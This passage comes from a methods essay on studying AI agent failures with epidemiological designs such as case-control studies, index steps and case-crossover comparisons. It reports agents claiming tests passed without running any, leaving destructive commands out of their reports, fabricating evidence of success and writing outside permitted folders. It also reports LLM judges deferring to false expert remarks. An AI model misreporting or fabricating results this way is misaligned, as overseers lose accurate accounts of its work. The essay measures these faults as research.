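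The false sentence overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one run, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then failed the run because the expert had said it failed. For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of the harmful changes were of this kind, in which the judge found the right evidence and then deferred to the expert. A remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run still overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

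A second experiment was closer to the coding of exposures. One of the judges read failed runs and marked which of seven or nine error types each contained. It marked more error types when an added sentence asserted that the errors were present, and the effect was largest when the sentence sounded certain and came from an expert. A sentence asking the judge to check for the errors had much less effect. These results are a good reason to keep the study's hypothesis out of the judge's instructions.

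The sentences in these experiments were false, whereas a judge in a case-control study would learn the true outcome. But a true statement can also lead the judge to label the same behaviour differently depending on how the run ended, and the odds ratio is biased whenever that happens.

Removing the word "failed" from a transcript usually doesn't hide the outcome, because the last few steps reveal it. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges of single actions in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They took runs that eventually succeeded, hid the outcome labels, and asked whether a particular action had helped. One judge, JEV, gave the actions an average score of 0.41 when shown each run only up to that action, and 0.59 when shown the whole run. The other five models also gave higher scores when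 shown the whole run.

Some of that rise is reasonable, because the later steps show what the action led to. But an exposure label should depend only on what the agent did, and these labels also depended on what happened afterwards.

The wording of the question also mattered. Liu and colleagues showed JEV 462 complete runs and compared its scores for actions that achieved a subgoal and actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.05 when they asked whether the task would succeed and 0.36 when they asked whether the action had helped. Narrow questions are probably safer for exposures too. "Did the system refuse a command?" leaves a judge less room for interpretation than "Was the agent careless?"

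One could also show the judge everything and tell it to ignore the outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a similar instruction on 90 short everyday situations. Models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what happened or after being told that the outcome had occurred and asked to set that aside and judge from the situation alone. People who know an outcome usually find it more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Four model configurations instead gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates, for example, were 1.9 points lower at its low reasoning setting and 4.0 points lower at its high one.

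Leaving out the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points for Gemini at its high setting. The models may have been overcorrecting, although Jhang does not identify a cause. Other tasks give different results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people.

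Brown and colleagues also tried adding one line that told the judge not to defer to any earlier verdict. With this warning, the false sentence overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement only reduced the share to 16%. The people who wrote the warning knew exactly what influence it had to counter, so 5% is probably optimistic, and withholding the outcome is safer than relying on a warning.

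### The agent's own account

Most agents finish by telling the user what they did. These reports are short, so coding exposures from them is quicker than coding from the full logs, but they can omit most of the agent's actions. In the 5,115 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the report with the log, the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions.

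If agents reported only 9.4% of blocked commands after both failures and successes, the odds ratio in the invented population would fall from 4.84 to 2.99. However, the reporting rates may differ slightly between the two groups. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out 1.6 percentage points more of the actions, a difference equal to about a sixth of the 9.4% reporting rate. If agents mentioned 8.6% of the blocks in failed sessions and 10.2% in successful ones, the odds ratio would be 2.50. The slightly fuller record of successful sessions biases the odds ratio downwards in this case.

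Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader can learn from coding agents' reports. They had agents work on 37 software-repair tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failed attempts and remaining risks. A language model that read only the reports answered 52.0% correctly, while the same model with the full record answered 92.7% correctly. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests, so it also occurs in successful runs.

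An agent's report often mentions a subject but omits the important details. Two annotators examined a sample of the missing information, and one put 55% of it in this category while the other put 59%. For example, one agent reported that it had tested its work with a fake version of a database program, but didn't mention that it had written two test scripts or explain what each one did.

An agent's report can also be wrong. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, but according to the log it never ran any. They also found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. An investigator who relied on these reports would therefore miss many agents that abandoned their plans.

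False claims are worth studying as exposures in their own right, as long as the investigator checks them against the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a method that does this by counting runs in which the agent says that tests pass without having run any, or executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

An agent's explanation of why it failed is the closest thing to a patient's memory, and Nakayashiki's experiment shows how chance can shape it. He invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools, one of which had clearly been more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the more reliable one, and Nakayashiki decided whether it worked. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model received the lesson, the result of the earlier run and the full record of both tools, and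 chose a tool for the next run.

When the better tool had failed by chance, the models picked the worse one in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from that failure. When they read an irrelevant note instead, they did so in 0.4%. These figures are averages over 11 models, five of which showed little or no effect. The rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when the instructions for writing the lesson also allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

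The agent's decision was the same, and correct, whether or not the tool worked. Nakayashiki measured what the lessons led to and did not count how many blamed the tool, but anyone who codes "chose the wrong tool" from lessons like these will probably find it more often after failures, even where the choices were identical. The odds ratio will then be too high. Such explanations can suggest exposures to look for, but the evidence for each exposure should come from the log.

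### Making the records comparable

Most importantly, before the study begins, the company should log every session at the same level of detail from the first step and save the full transcript before any software shortens it. Reviewers can't find a blocked command, for example, if it was never logged.

The investigator can then prepare the transcripts so that coders cannot easily tell failed runs from successful ones. She should remove the final message, the test results, any complaint from the user, and any folder names that reveal the outcome, and put the runs in random order. She should keep the agent's steps, because Mohammadi found that a judge needs them to catch faults that don't change the agent's reply.

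She should also cut the transcripts in both groups at the same step. If an agent fails at step 40, the coder sees that session and its controls only up to step 39. This fits with drawing controls from the runs still under way at each failure. Lu and colleagues cut every run at its halfway point, which hides the ending but leaves 50 steps of a 100-step run and only 20 of a 40-step run. The longer stretch gives the agent more chances to show the behaviour.

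To test whether the outcome is hidden from the coders, a researcher can ask them to guess it. If they do much better than chance, the transcripts still contain clues. She can also measure the bias by giving an LLM judge some of the successful runs twice, once with a false note that the run failed. Any difference in the exposures it marks is due to the note. Doll and Hill had a similar test by accident, because their interviewers wrongly believed that some patients had lung cancer.

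Some transcripts will not show whether the behaviour occurred. Hua and Lian checked whether agents had read the evidence they needed, and could not tell from the record in 2.5% of cases in one condition and 1.9% in the other. In the remaining cases, agents had read the evidence 17.6 percentage points more often when an expert had picked the files. Counting the unclear cases in the ways that would most shrink and most enlarge this difference gave a range of 15.2 to 19.6 points.

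The same calculation works for an odds ratio. Suppose 2% of the transcripts in each group of the case-control sample are unreadable. The odds ratio would be 5.2 if all the unreadable failures and none of the unreadable controls had a blocked command, and 4.2 if the reverse were true. Treating all the unreadable transcripts as having a blocked command gives 4.5, and treating them all as not having one gives 4.8, so this narrower range understates the uncertainty.

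Finally, she should have people re-label a random subset of each group without knowing the outcome or the judge's labels. Each subset has to include runs in which the judge found no block, because any blocks it missed are in those runs. If they find that the judge caught 95% of the blocks in failed sessions and 70% in successful ones, and marked no false ones, she can divide the counts by these shares. That gives 646/0.95 = 680 and 12,124/0.70 = 17,320, and the odds ratio is 4.84 again.

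But the subset must be large enough. Only about 35 of 200 randomly chosen controls will contain a blocked command. If the judge found 70% of those, its true detection rate could be from about 54% to 83%, and the corrected odds ratio could be from 3.5 to 5.9, even if everything else were known exactly. Hand labels also can't reveal blocks that are missing from the transcript itself. She needs a second source for those, such as the operating system's list of refused commands.

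## Establishing what came before the failure

A correctly labelled behaviour can still be mistaken for a cause if it came after the run had started to fail. An agent that has started to fail often retries commands, apologises to the user and searches files it would otherwise leave alone. These behaviours will be more common in failed runs even if they never cause a failure. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. Doll and Hill could rule it out because their patients had smoked for years before falling ill, but in a transcript the suspected cause and the failure may be only three steps apart.

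In the invented population, every blocked command that counted as an exposure came before the agent acted outside its folder. Suppose some agents also meet blocks afterwards, because they keep working where they have no permission, and 200 of the 660 unexposed failures contain such a late block. An investigator who searches whole transcripts will count 880 exposed failures and 460 unexposed ones. Her odds ratio will be

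(880 / 460) ÷ (17,320 / 81,340) = 8.98

instead of 4.84, even though she labelled every block correctly.

### When a run is lost and when it shows

Removing everything after the visible failure is not enough, because a run can be lost long before anyone could notice. In *Failure as a Process*, researchers marked three points in 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents:

- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure
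- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on track
- the first visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one

In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, and the failure was locked in by about step 12. The median first visible sign of failure came at about step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps. One agent had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and it started building in the wrong folder. The failure was locked in by step 6, but the first error message came at step 23.

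Many behaviors that look like causes of failure happen after lock-in. In 28% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 24% it mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, and in 15% it mostly repeated the same approach. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. Fabrication would therefore have a high odds ratio in a study of whole transcripts, although it rarely began early enough to cause the failure.

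The timing of the three points is uncertain. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed closely on all three, but they were checking labels drafted by a language model, which may have made their answers more similar. They also knew how each run ended. "Lock-in" means only that the agent did not recover after that step, and finding out whether it could have would require rerunning it from there.

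Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to find the earliest fault that led to each failure in runs by teams of agents. In 88 runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through. People had already marked the decisive step in each of these runs, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model's step matched theirs in 40 runs, was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and was later in 11. Three steps is a large difference if the decisive error typically comes at step 7.

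### Index steps

The usual remedy is to give every run a cut-off and ignore everything from that point on. Medical researchers call this cut-off the index date. *Medication safety research by observational study design* (Lao, Chui and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of contraceptive pills and blood clots that used one. Each woman with a clot had up to five controls, and the date of her diagnosis was the index date for all of them. The researchers then counted both groups' prescriptions in the year before that date.

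For agents, the investigator can set an index step for each case by a fixed rule, such as the first write outside the folder. She then assigns the same step number to a control chosen from the runs still under way at that step, and counts only exposures that came before it.

Suppose session A writes outside its folder at step 40 and session C does so at step 31, and each has one control.

| Session | Index step | Blocked command at | Exposed? |
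|---|---|---|---|
| A (case) | 40 | step 22 | Yes |
| B (control for A) | 40 | step 55 | No |
| C (case) | 31 | step 33 | No |
| D (control for C) | 31 | step 12 | Yes |

A search of the whole transcripts would have marked all four sessions as exposed.

Step numbers are comparable only if the agents use the same software. For example, SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as OpenHands, another coding agent, according to *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*.

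An unsafe act such as a forbidden write has an exact step in the log, but for task failure the right index step depends on the question. To learn what leads agents into decisive errors, an investigator should put the index step at the decisive error. To learn why agents don't recover, she should put it at lock-in and draw her controls from runs in which the agent also made an error. There are plenty of these, since the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process*.

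Choosing an index step does not fully remove reverse causation, because the trouble can start before that step. The same problem arises in medicine when a doctor prescribes a drug for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, and the drug then seems to have caused the disease. Lao and colleagues call this protopathic bias. Similarly, an agent that has lost track of which folder it is in may start searching widely a few steps before it writes in the wrong place, so the searching seems to have caused the error.

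One check is to repeat the analysis with gaps of, say, 0, 5 and 10 steps before the index step. If wide searching has an odds ratio of 4 with no gap and 1 with a gap of 10, it is probably either an early symptom or a cause that acts within a few steps, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which. If the odds ratio stays near 4, wide searching is less likely to be an early symptom, though the agent may have been in trouble for more than ten steps.

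### Unequal opportunity

Index steps also solve the problem that longer runs have more chances to show any behaviour. Epidemiologists call the resulting error time-window bias, also known as opportunity bias.

A well-known example comes from research on statins, which lower cholesterol. As *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* recounts, Suissa and colleagues showed in 2011 why statins had appeared to protect against lung cancer. For patients with cancer, the original investigators had counted only statins taken before the diagnosis. The controls had no such limit, so they had more time to take a statin.

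With agents, the bias can go in either direction. Suppose a behaviour is unrelated to failure and has a 1% chance of occurring at each step. The chance that it occurs at least once in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps searched in failed runs | Steps searched in successful runs | Failed runs with the behaviour | Successful runs with the behaviour | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | All 30 | 39% | 26% | 1.86 |
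| The 25 before the failure | All 50 | 22% | 39% | 0.44 |
| The first 25 | The first 25 | 22% | 22% | 1.00 |

The first row is typical of task failure, where failed runs tend to be longer. The second row is typical of unsafe acts, if the investigator reads failed runs only up to the act but reads successful runs to the end.

If investigators search whole runs and adjust for final length, they can remove part of the effect they want to measure, because a behaviour that causes trouble also makes the run longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

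Successful runs in *Failure as a Process* may also have responded to errors more often partly because they had more chances to do so. Before lock-in, the point after which recovery is impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. The paper concludes that recovery depends on whether the agent acts on such signals. But successful runs never lock in, so all their steps count, while half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12. In many failed runs, the first signal came only after lock-in. A fairer comparison would look at how agents responded to signals that appeared at the same step.

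### Runs that must last long enough to be exposed

Some exposures can occur only late in a run, so a run that fails early never has the chance to be exposed. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) illustrates the problem by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. The prize usually comes years after the discovery, and a scientist who dies in between can't win it. If a study follows everyone from the date of the discovery, the winners are certain to survive the period between discovery and award, which epidemiologists call immortal time.

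Suppose an agent's software replaces the older part of a session with a summary at step 40, in half of the sessions that get that far. The summaries have no effect on failure. Of 10,000 sessions, 3,000 fail before step 40, and 30% of the remaining 7,000 fail later.

| | Sessions | Failed | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a summary | 3,500 | 1,050 | 30% |
| No summary, but reached step 40 | 3,500 | 1,050 | 30% |
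| Failed before step 40 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

An analyst who compares sessions with and without a summary will find failure risks of 30% and 62%, because all 3,000 early failures count as having no summary. The summaries will seem to halve the risk, and a case-control study would give an odds ratio of 0.26.

The analyst has to start both groups at step 40, which gives a failure risk of 30% in each. Epidemiologists call this a landmark analysis. If the analyst starts only the sessions with a summary at step 40 and the others at step 1, the early failures are still all in one group, and the risks are still 30% and 62%. Yang and colleagues warn that a landmark analysis can introduce selection bias if the exposure may come before the landmark and affects who reaches it. For example, if summaries could come at any time and often caused early failures, the sessions that still reached step 40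 after a summary would be unusually robust.

Another option is to let the exposure change during the run. Each step of each run becomes a row of data, and the analyst fits the model

ln[*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))] = α(*t*) + β*x*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the chance that a run fails at step *t* if it has not failed before, α(*t*) lets that chance vary by step, and *x*(*t*) is 0 until the summary and 1 afterwards. If a session receives a summary at step 40, its first 39 steps therefore count as unexposed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model of this type, with exposures that don't change during an episode, to study when agents first make a claim that ends the episode. Agents that never make such a claim stay in the data until the 20-step limit.

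Neither method makes the runs that reach step 40 similar in other respects. For instance, if summaries are more common on certain tasks, the analyst still has to account for the task.

### Look-ahead leakage

Cutting every run at the same percentage of its length reveals how long each run lasted, because the cut point depends on the final length. If the first quarter of a run contains 10 steps, the run lasted about 40. Someone watching the agent at step 10 couldn't know whether that was 25% of the run or 10%, because the run hadn't ended yet.

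In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps a predictor. They rebuilt Automata, a published system that predicts whether an agent will fail, and tested it on runs of SWE-agent. They scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Lu and colleagues also used to test their codebook. AUROC is how often a predictor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

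| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The first 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar to the number in the first 25% | 0.566 |
| A fixed amount of text | 0.571 |
| The final length of the run and nothing else | 0.614 |

Automata was 0.130 better than guessing when given the first 25% of each run. Its apparent advantage fell by about half, to 0.066, when it was given a fixed number of turns, a cutoff that doesn't depend on the run's final length. The final length alone predicted failure almost as well as the first quarter of the transcript did.

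Any exposure measured over a percentage of a run has the same problem, so run length may account for part of Lu and colleagues' scores of 0.62 to 0.77, which came from the first half of each run.

Cutting every transcript at the same step limits a predictor to information available at that point, but it excludes runs that ended earlier. In the SWE-agent data, 79,929 runs were long enough for a prediction after two turns and 35,554 for one after twenty. A predictor may therefore do better at turn twenty because it is being tested on different runs. To avoid this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared predictions at several early turns on the same 63,657 runs, all of which lasted at least ten turns.

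### Comparing a run with itself

Index steps make the timing comparable, but cases and controls may still differ in their tasks, models and instructions. In 1991 the epidemiologist Maclure proposed the case-crossover study, which avoids this problem by using only cases. The investigator compares the period just before the event with an earlier period in the same person. Anything that stays the same, such as a person's genes, can't explain a difference between the two periods.

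One early study tested whether heavy exertion triggers heart attacks. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2022) describes a simplified version. The investigator asks patients whether they exercised in the hour before their heart attack and in the same hour the day before. She divides the number who exercised only before the heart attack by the number who exercised only on the previous day. The original study estimated a ratio of 5.9, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 7.7.

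The investigator compares the steps just before an agent's unsafe act with earlier steps of the same run. Suppose she takes 200 sessions in which the agent wrote outside its folder. In each session, she looks for a blocked command in the ten steps before the write and in an earlier ten-step window, with a ten-step gap between the two. For a write at step 50, the windows are steps 40–49 and steps 20–29.

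| Blocked command in | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The later window only | 60 |
| The earlier window only | 20 |
| Both windows | 15 |
| Neither window | 105 |

The odds ratio is 60/20 = 3. The other 120 sessions don't affect it, because their exposure was the same in both windows. The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/60 + 1/20) = 0.26, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 5.0.

This result might seem to show that a blocked command makes an unsafe write more likely within the next ten steps. But blocks may become more common during any session, for example because agents read files first and try to change them later. The investigator can check for such a drift in successful sessions. She gives each of them the index step of a case and looks at the same two windows. If 40 of them have a block only in the later window and 20 only in the earlier one, the drift is 40/20 = 2,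 and the corrected odds ratio is

3 / 2 = 1.5

Epidemiologists call this a case-time-control study. The correction also adds uncertainty, because the drift has to be estimated too. The standard error is now √(1/60 + 1/20 + 1/40 + 1/20) = 0.38, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.1, so we can no longer rule out that blocks have no effect.

Lao and colleagues describe a study of blood-thinning drugs and bleeding around the brain in which the same thing happened. Use of the drugs rose during the study period. For one type of drug, the odds ratio fell from 2.90 to 1.98 after the correction, and its interval then included 1.

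The correction works only if exposure would have drifted equally in both groups. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who are about to fall ill may already be sicker than the controls and so take more medicine. If exposure in the failing sessions would have drifted by a factor of 3 anyway, because the agents were already struggling, the true odds ratio would be 1 instead of 1.5. The controls can instead come from sessions that fail later. A session that writes outside its folder at step 90 can be used to estimate the drift for one that did so at step 50, and the two are probably more alike than a failed session and a successful one.

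### When the case-crossover design fails

Maclure and Mittleman (2000) concluded that the case-crossover design works best when the exposure comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. A forbidden write is abrupt, but a gradual failure, such as building on a false assumption for twenty steps, has no clear moment to look back from.

The condition that effects be brief is the hardest for agents to meet, because earlier events usually stay in the agent's context (the text the model reads before each step). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. On a simple, repetitive task, one model stayed accurate for longer when its context included only its most recent turns. The effect does not occur in every model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*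 (2026) notes that it disappeared in the same experiments when models reasoned before answering.

The effects of a mistake can also last outside the agent's context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes the agent's record of an error from the error's effects on the environment. If an agent has overwritten a settings file, deleting that step from its context does not restore the file.

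Lasting effects can hide a real cause. Suppose a blocked command triples the risk of an unsafe write for the rest of the session, and there is no drift. A session with a block only in the earlier window then has the same risk at the time of the write as a session with a block only in the later window. There might therefore be 40 sessions of each type, which would give an odds ratio of 1 despite the tripled risk. In medicine, investigators often leave a gap between the two windows so that a drug can wear off, but a ten-step gap helps little if the agent can still read about the block.

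Lasting exposures cause a different error. If an agent loads a set of instructions at step 20 and keeps them until the end, no session can have them only in the earlier window, so the odds ratio is infinite even if the instructions are harmless. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days in a row. The true rate ratio was 4.0, but the standard analysis gave odds ratios as high as 7.8. Another common method, which compares each earlier window with the later one separately, removed the bias.

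Exposures that never change, such as the model or the user's original instructions, are the same in both windows, so the design can't be used to estimate their effects. The design can help explain why an agent acted unsafely at step 50 and not at step 30, but not why that agent acted unsafely and another didn't.

Exposures that rarely change are also a problem. *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* (Doerken, Mockenhaupt and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed a study of 30 drugs and severe skin reactions, using only the patients who had a reaction. The extreme estimates all came from drugs with at most one patient exposed only in the later period, or at most one exposed only in the earlier period. The standard method put 17 of the 30 drugs in the right risk class, while methods that pull extreme estimates towards no effect got up to 22 right.

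Shahn and colleagues consider the design useful for testing whether an exposure has any effect, but they urge caution about the estimated size of that effect. Even when the exposure's effect is brief, the estimate can be biased if another factor strongly raises the risk at many different times. In an agent, that factor could be a mistaken belief about which folder it is allowed to use.

When effects accumulate, it is better to compare different runs at the same step and count how many blocks each has met so far, but differences between tasks and models can then distort the result again.

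## Task difficulty and model strength as confounders

Hard tasks can make an agent more likely to run into a blocked command and to fail. Both effects occur in the invented population, which has 80,000 sessions on easy tasks and 20,000 on hard ones.

| | Sessions | Failed | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, met a blocked command | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| Easy task, met no blocked command | 72,000 | 360 | 0.5% |
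| Hard task, met a blocked command | 10,000 | 600 | 6.0% |
| Hard task, met no blocked command | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |

On easy tasks, sessions with a blocked command fail twice as often as the others, and the same is true on hard tasks. The overall risk ratio is higher, at 4.69, because 56% of sessions with a block are on hard tasks, compared with 12% of sessions without one.

Hard tasks would produce an association between blocks and failure even if blocks made no difference. Suppose easy sessions failed 0.5% of the time and hard ones 3%, with or without a block. Then 340 of the 18,000 sessions with a block would fail (1.9%), compared with 0.8% of the others, for a risk ratio of 2.35.

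### Stratifying by difficulty

An investigator can remove this distortion by comparing sessions only with others of the same difficulty. Epidemiologists call this stratification, and each group is a stratum. The Mantel–Haenszel method then combines the strata into one odds ratio. With the cell names from Cornfield's argument, and *n* for the number of sessions in a stratum, the formula is

Σ(*ad* / *n*) ÷ Σ(*bc* / *n*)

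where each sum runs over all the strata. In the invented population:

- easy tasks add 80 × 71,640 / 80,000 = 71.64 to the first sum and 7,920 × 360 / 80,000 = 35.64 to the second
- hard tasks add 600 × 9,700 / 20,000 = 291 to the first sum and 9,400 × 300 / 20,000 = 141 to the second

The adjusted odds ratio is 362.64 / 176.64 = 2.05, down from 4.84.

The investigator can do this with just the 2,680 sessions in her case-control sample. If she labels them as easy or hard, the method gives about 2.04, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 2.5. Her unadjusted interval ran from 4.1 to 5.8, and a larger sample would have narrowed it without bringing it closer to 2.

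The method assumes the odds ratio is about the same in every stratum. Here it is 2.01 on easy tasks and 2.06 on hard ones, so a single figure describes both well. If blocks were harmful only on hard tasks, she should report the two odds ratios separately.

Model strength can confound the result in the same way. Suppose the company uses two models. The weaker one misreads its permissions more often, so it is blocked more often, and it also fails more often for other reasons. The investigator then needs four strata, one for each combination of model and difficulty.

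### Do longer runs fail more?

Adjusting for only one of these confounders can reverse a result. For example, researchers have reached different conclusions about the length of agent runs depending on what they held constant.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found that each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. In percentage terms, the gap was smallest for SWE-agent (178 steps against 158) and largest for OpenHands (99 against 54). The researchers suggested that stopping runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway. But each agent's failures and successes came from different tasks, and a hard task may take longer even when the agent solves it.

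*Beyond Resolution Rates* could separate the two explanations better, because it had 9,374 transcripts from 19 agents that had attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were again longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. The study then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. They were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

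This second comparison is between different agents, so it doesn't show that taking more steps helps an agent succeed. The agents' success rates ranged from 15.1% to 79.2%, so on any one task, strong agents produce most of the successes and weak agents most of the failures. If strong agents tend to take more steps, successful runs will be longer even if the extra steps contribute nothing. The agents did have fixed habits. One of the weakest started editing immediately whether the task was simple or complex, while one of the strongest spent about nine steps reading first. The researchers acknowledge that agent identity confounds this comparison.

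An invented example shows how both findings can arise even when length has no effect on whether a run fails. Two models attempt each of two tasks ten times, and runs in the same cell of the table all have the same length.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 40 steps, 1 of 10 runs fails | 60 steps, 5 of 10 fail |
| Weak model | 20 steps, 5 of 10 fail | 40 steps, 9 of 10 fail |

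Failed runs are longer on average than successful ones within each model, but shorter within each task. The strong model's failed runs average 57 steps and its successful ones 47, while the weak model's average 33 and 23. On the easy task, failed runs average 23 steps and successful ones 33, and on the hard task the averages are 47 and 57.

### The same model on the same task

Holding task difficulty and model strength constant requires a model to attempt the same task several times. A model–task unit consists of all the runs of one model, in one configuration, on one task. A unit is mixed if it contains at least one failed and one successful run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues collected four public data sets with repeated attempts.

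| Data set | Models | Tasks | Runs | Share that failed | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 3 | 3,591 | 80,036 | 83% | 926 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 1 | 6,306 | 67,074 | 52% | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 | 134 | 6,834 | 58% | 500 |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 2 | 500 | 10,000 | not reported | 377 |

In the last of these data sets, they tested whether the length of a run so far predicts failure, using runs by one of the two models, Laguna-XS.2, after one, three, five and ten turns. Within units, length scored an AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503, barely better than guessing. Across all tasks, however, it predicted failure better than a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Early length therefore helps to identify hard tasks but barely helps to predict which attempt at a task will fail.

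This result concerns length at early turns, not final length, so it doesn't settle whether longer runs fail more. All the runs were cut at the same turn, so their lengths differed only in how much text they contained by then. A run that lasts 80 turns may look normal at turn ten. In the same data set, a predictor using behaviour over whole runs, including the number of turns, reached 0.656 within units, so final length may well be related to failure. Even if it is, failing could have made the runs longer.

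The relationship could also reverse on some tasks. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) studied the written reasoning of models working on math problems without tools. Twenty-two problems had enough successes and failures by the same model to compare. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with hardly any reasoning.

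### Predicting failure without reading the run

Task difficulty can also make a predictor of failure look much better than it is. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that attempted two tasks ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. A predictor could look accurate here without using the transcripts at all, by giving every run of the first task a score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9.

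The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, all of them failures on the second task paired with successes on the first. It ranks one pair incorrectly. In each of the other 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have equal scores, so the pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although within each task the predictor does no better than guessing.

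The general formula is

pooled AUROC = *w* × AUROC within units + (1 − *w*) × AUROC across units

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same unit. In the example *w* is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. Only 38,576 of the more than one billion pairs in SWE-rebench come from the same unit. In all the data sets, more than 99.9% of pairs compare runs from different units, so the pooled score barely depends on whether a predictor can tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

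The table shows the results for the SWE-agent runs. The "difficulty oracle" scores each run by how often the same model failed on the same task, so it uses no information about the run itself.

| Basis for the prediction | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within units |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Text of the task and name of the project | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the transcript | 0.644 | 0.517 |
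| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

An unadjusted odds ratio has the same weakness, because it compares failures on some tasks with successes on others. A behaviour that occurs mainly on hard tasks will have a high odds ratio even if it never affects the outcome.

Better predictors still scored close to chance within units. EarlyEval, a published tool, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, when its within-unit AUROC was necessarily 0.500. By the end of the run, its pooled AUROC had reached 0.77, but its within-unit AUROC was still below 0.58. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations averaged about 0.51 within units, though they could identify the project almost perfectly.

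Bulut found a similar pattern in reasoning. A classifier using a model's activations after only four tokens (pieces of words) scored 0.849 across 128 problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it scored 0.496.

### When behaviour starts to matter

Transcripts do contain some information about individual runs, and more of it appears later in the run. Among the SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the score within units rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth. But on SWE-rebench, it stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth.

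The difference may be due to model strength, since SWE-rebench used a much stronger model. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failure was harder to predict for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.66. The score was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The scores for individual models are rough because the data set has only 1,000 within-unit pairs, about 59 per model. The SWE-agent runs show the same tendency with far more data. At the tenth turn, the score was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

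A risk factor found in a weak model may not apply to a stronger one. An investigator who has runs from several models should report the odds ratio for each model, provided there are enough failures.

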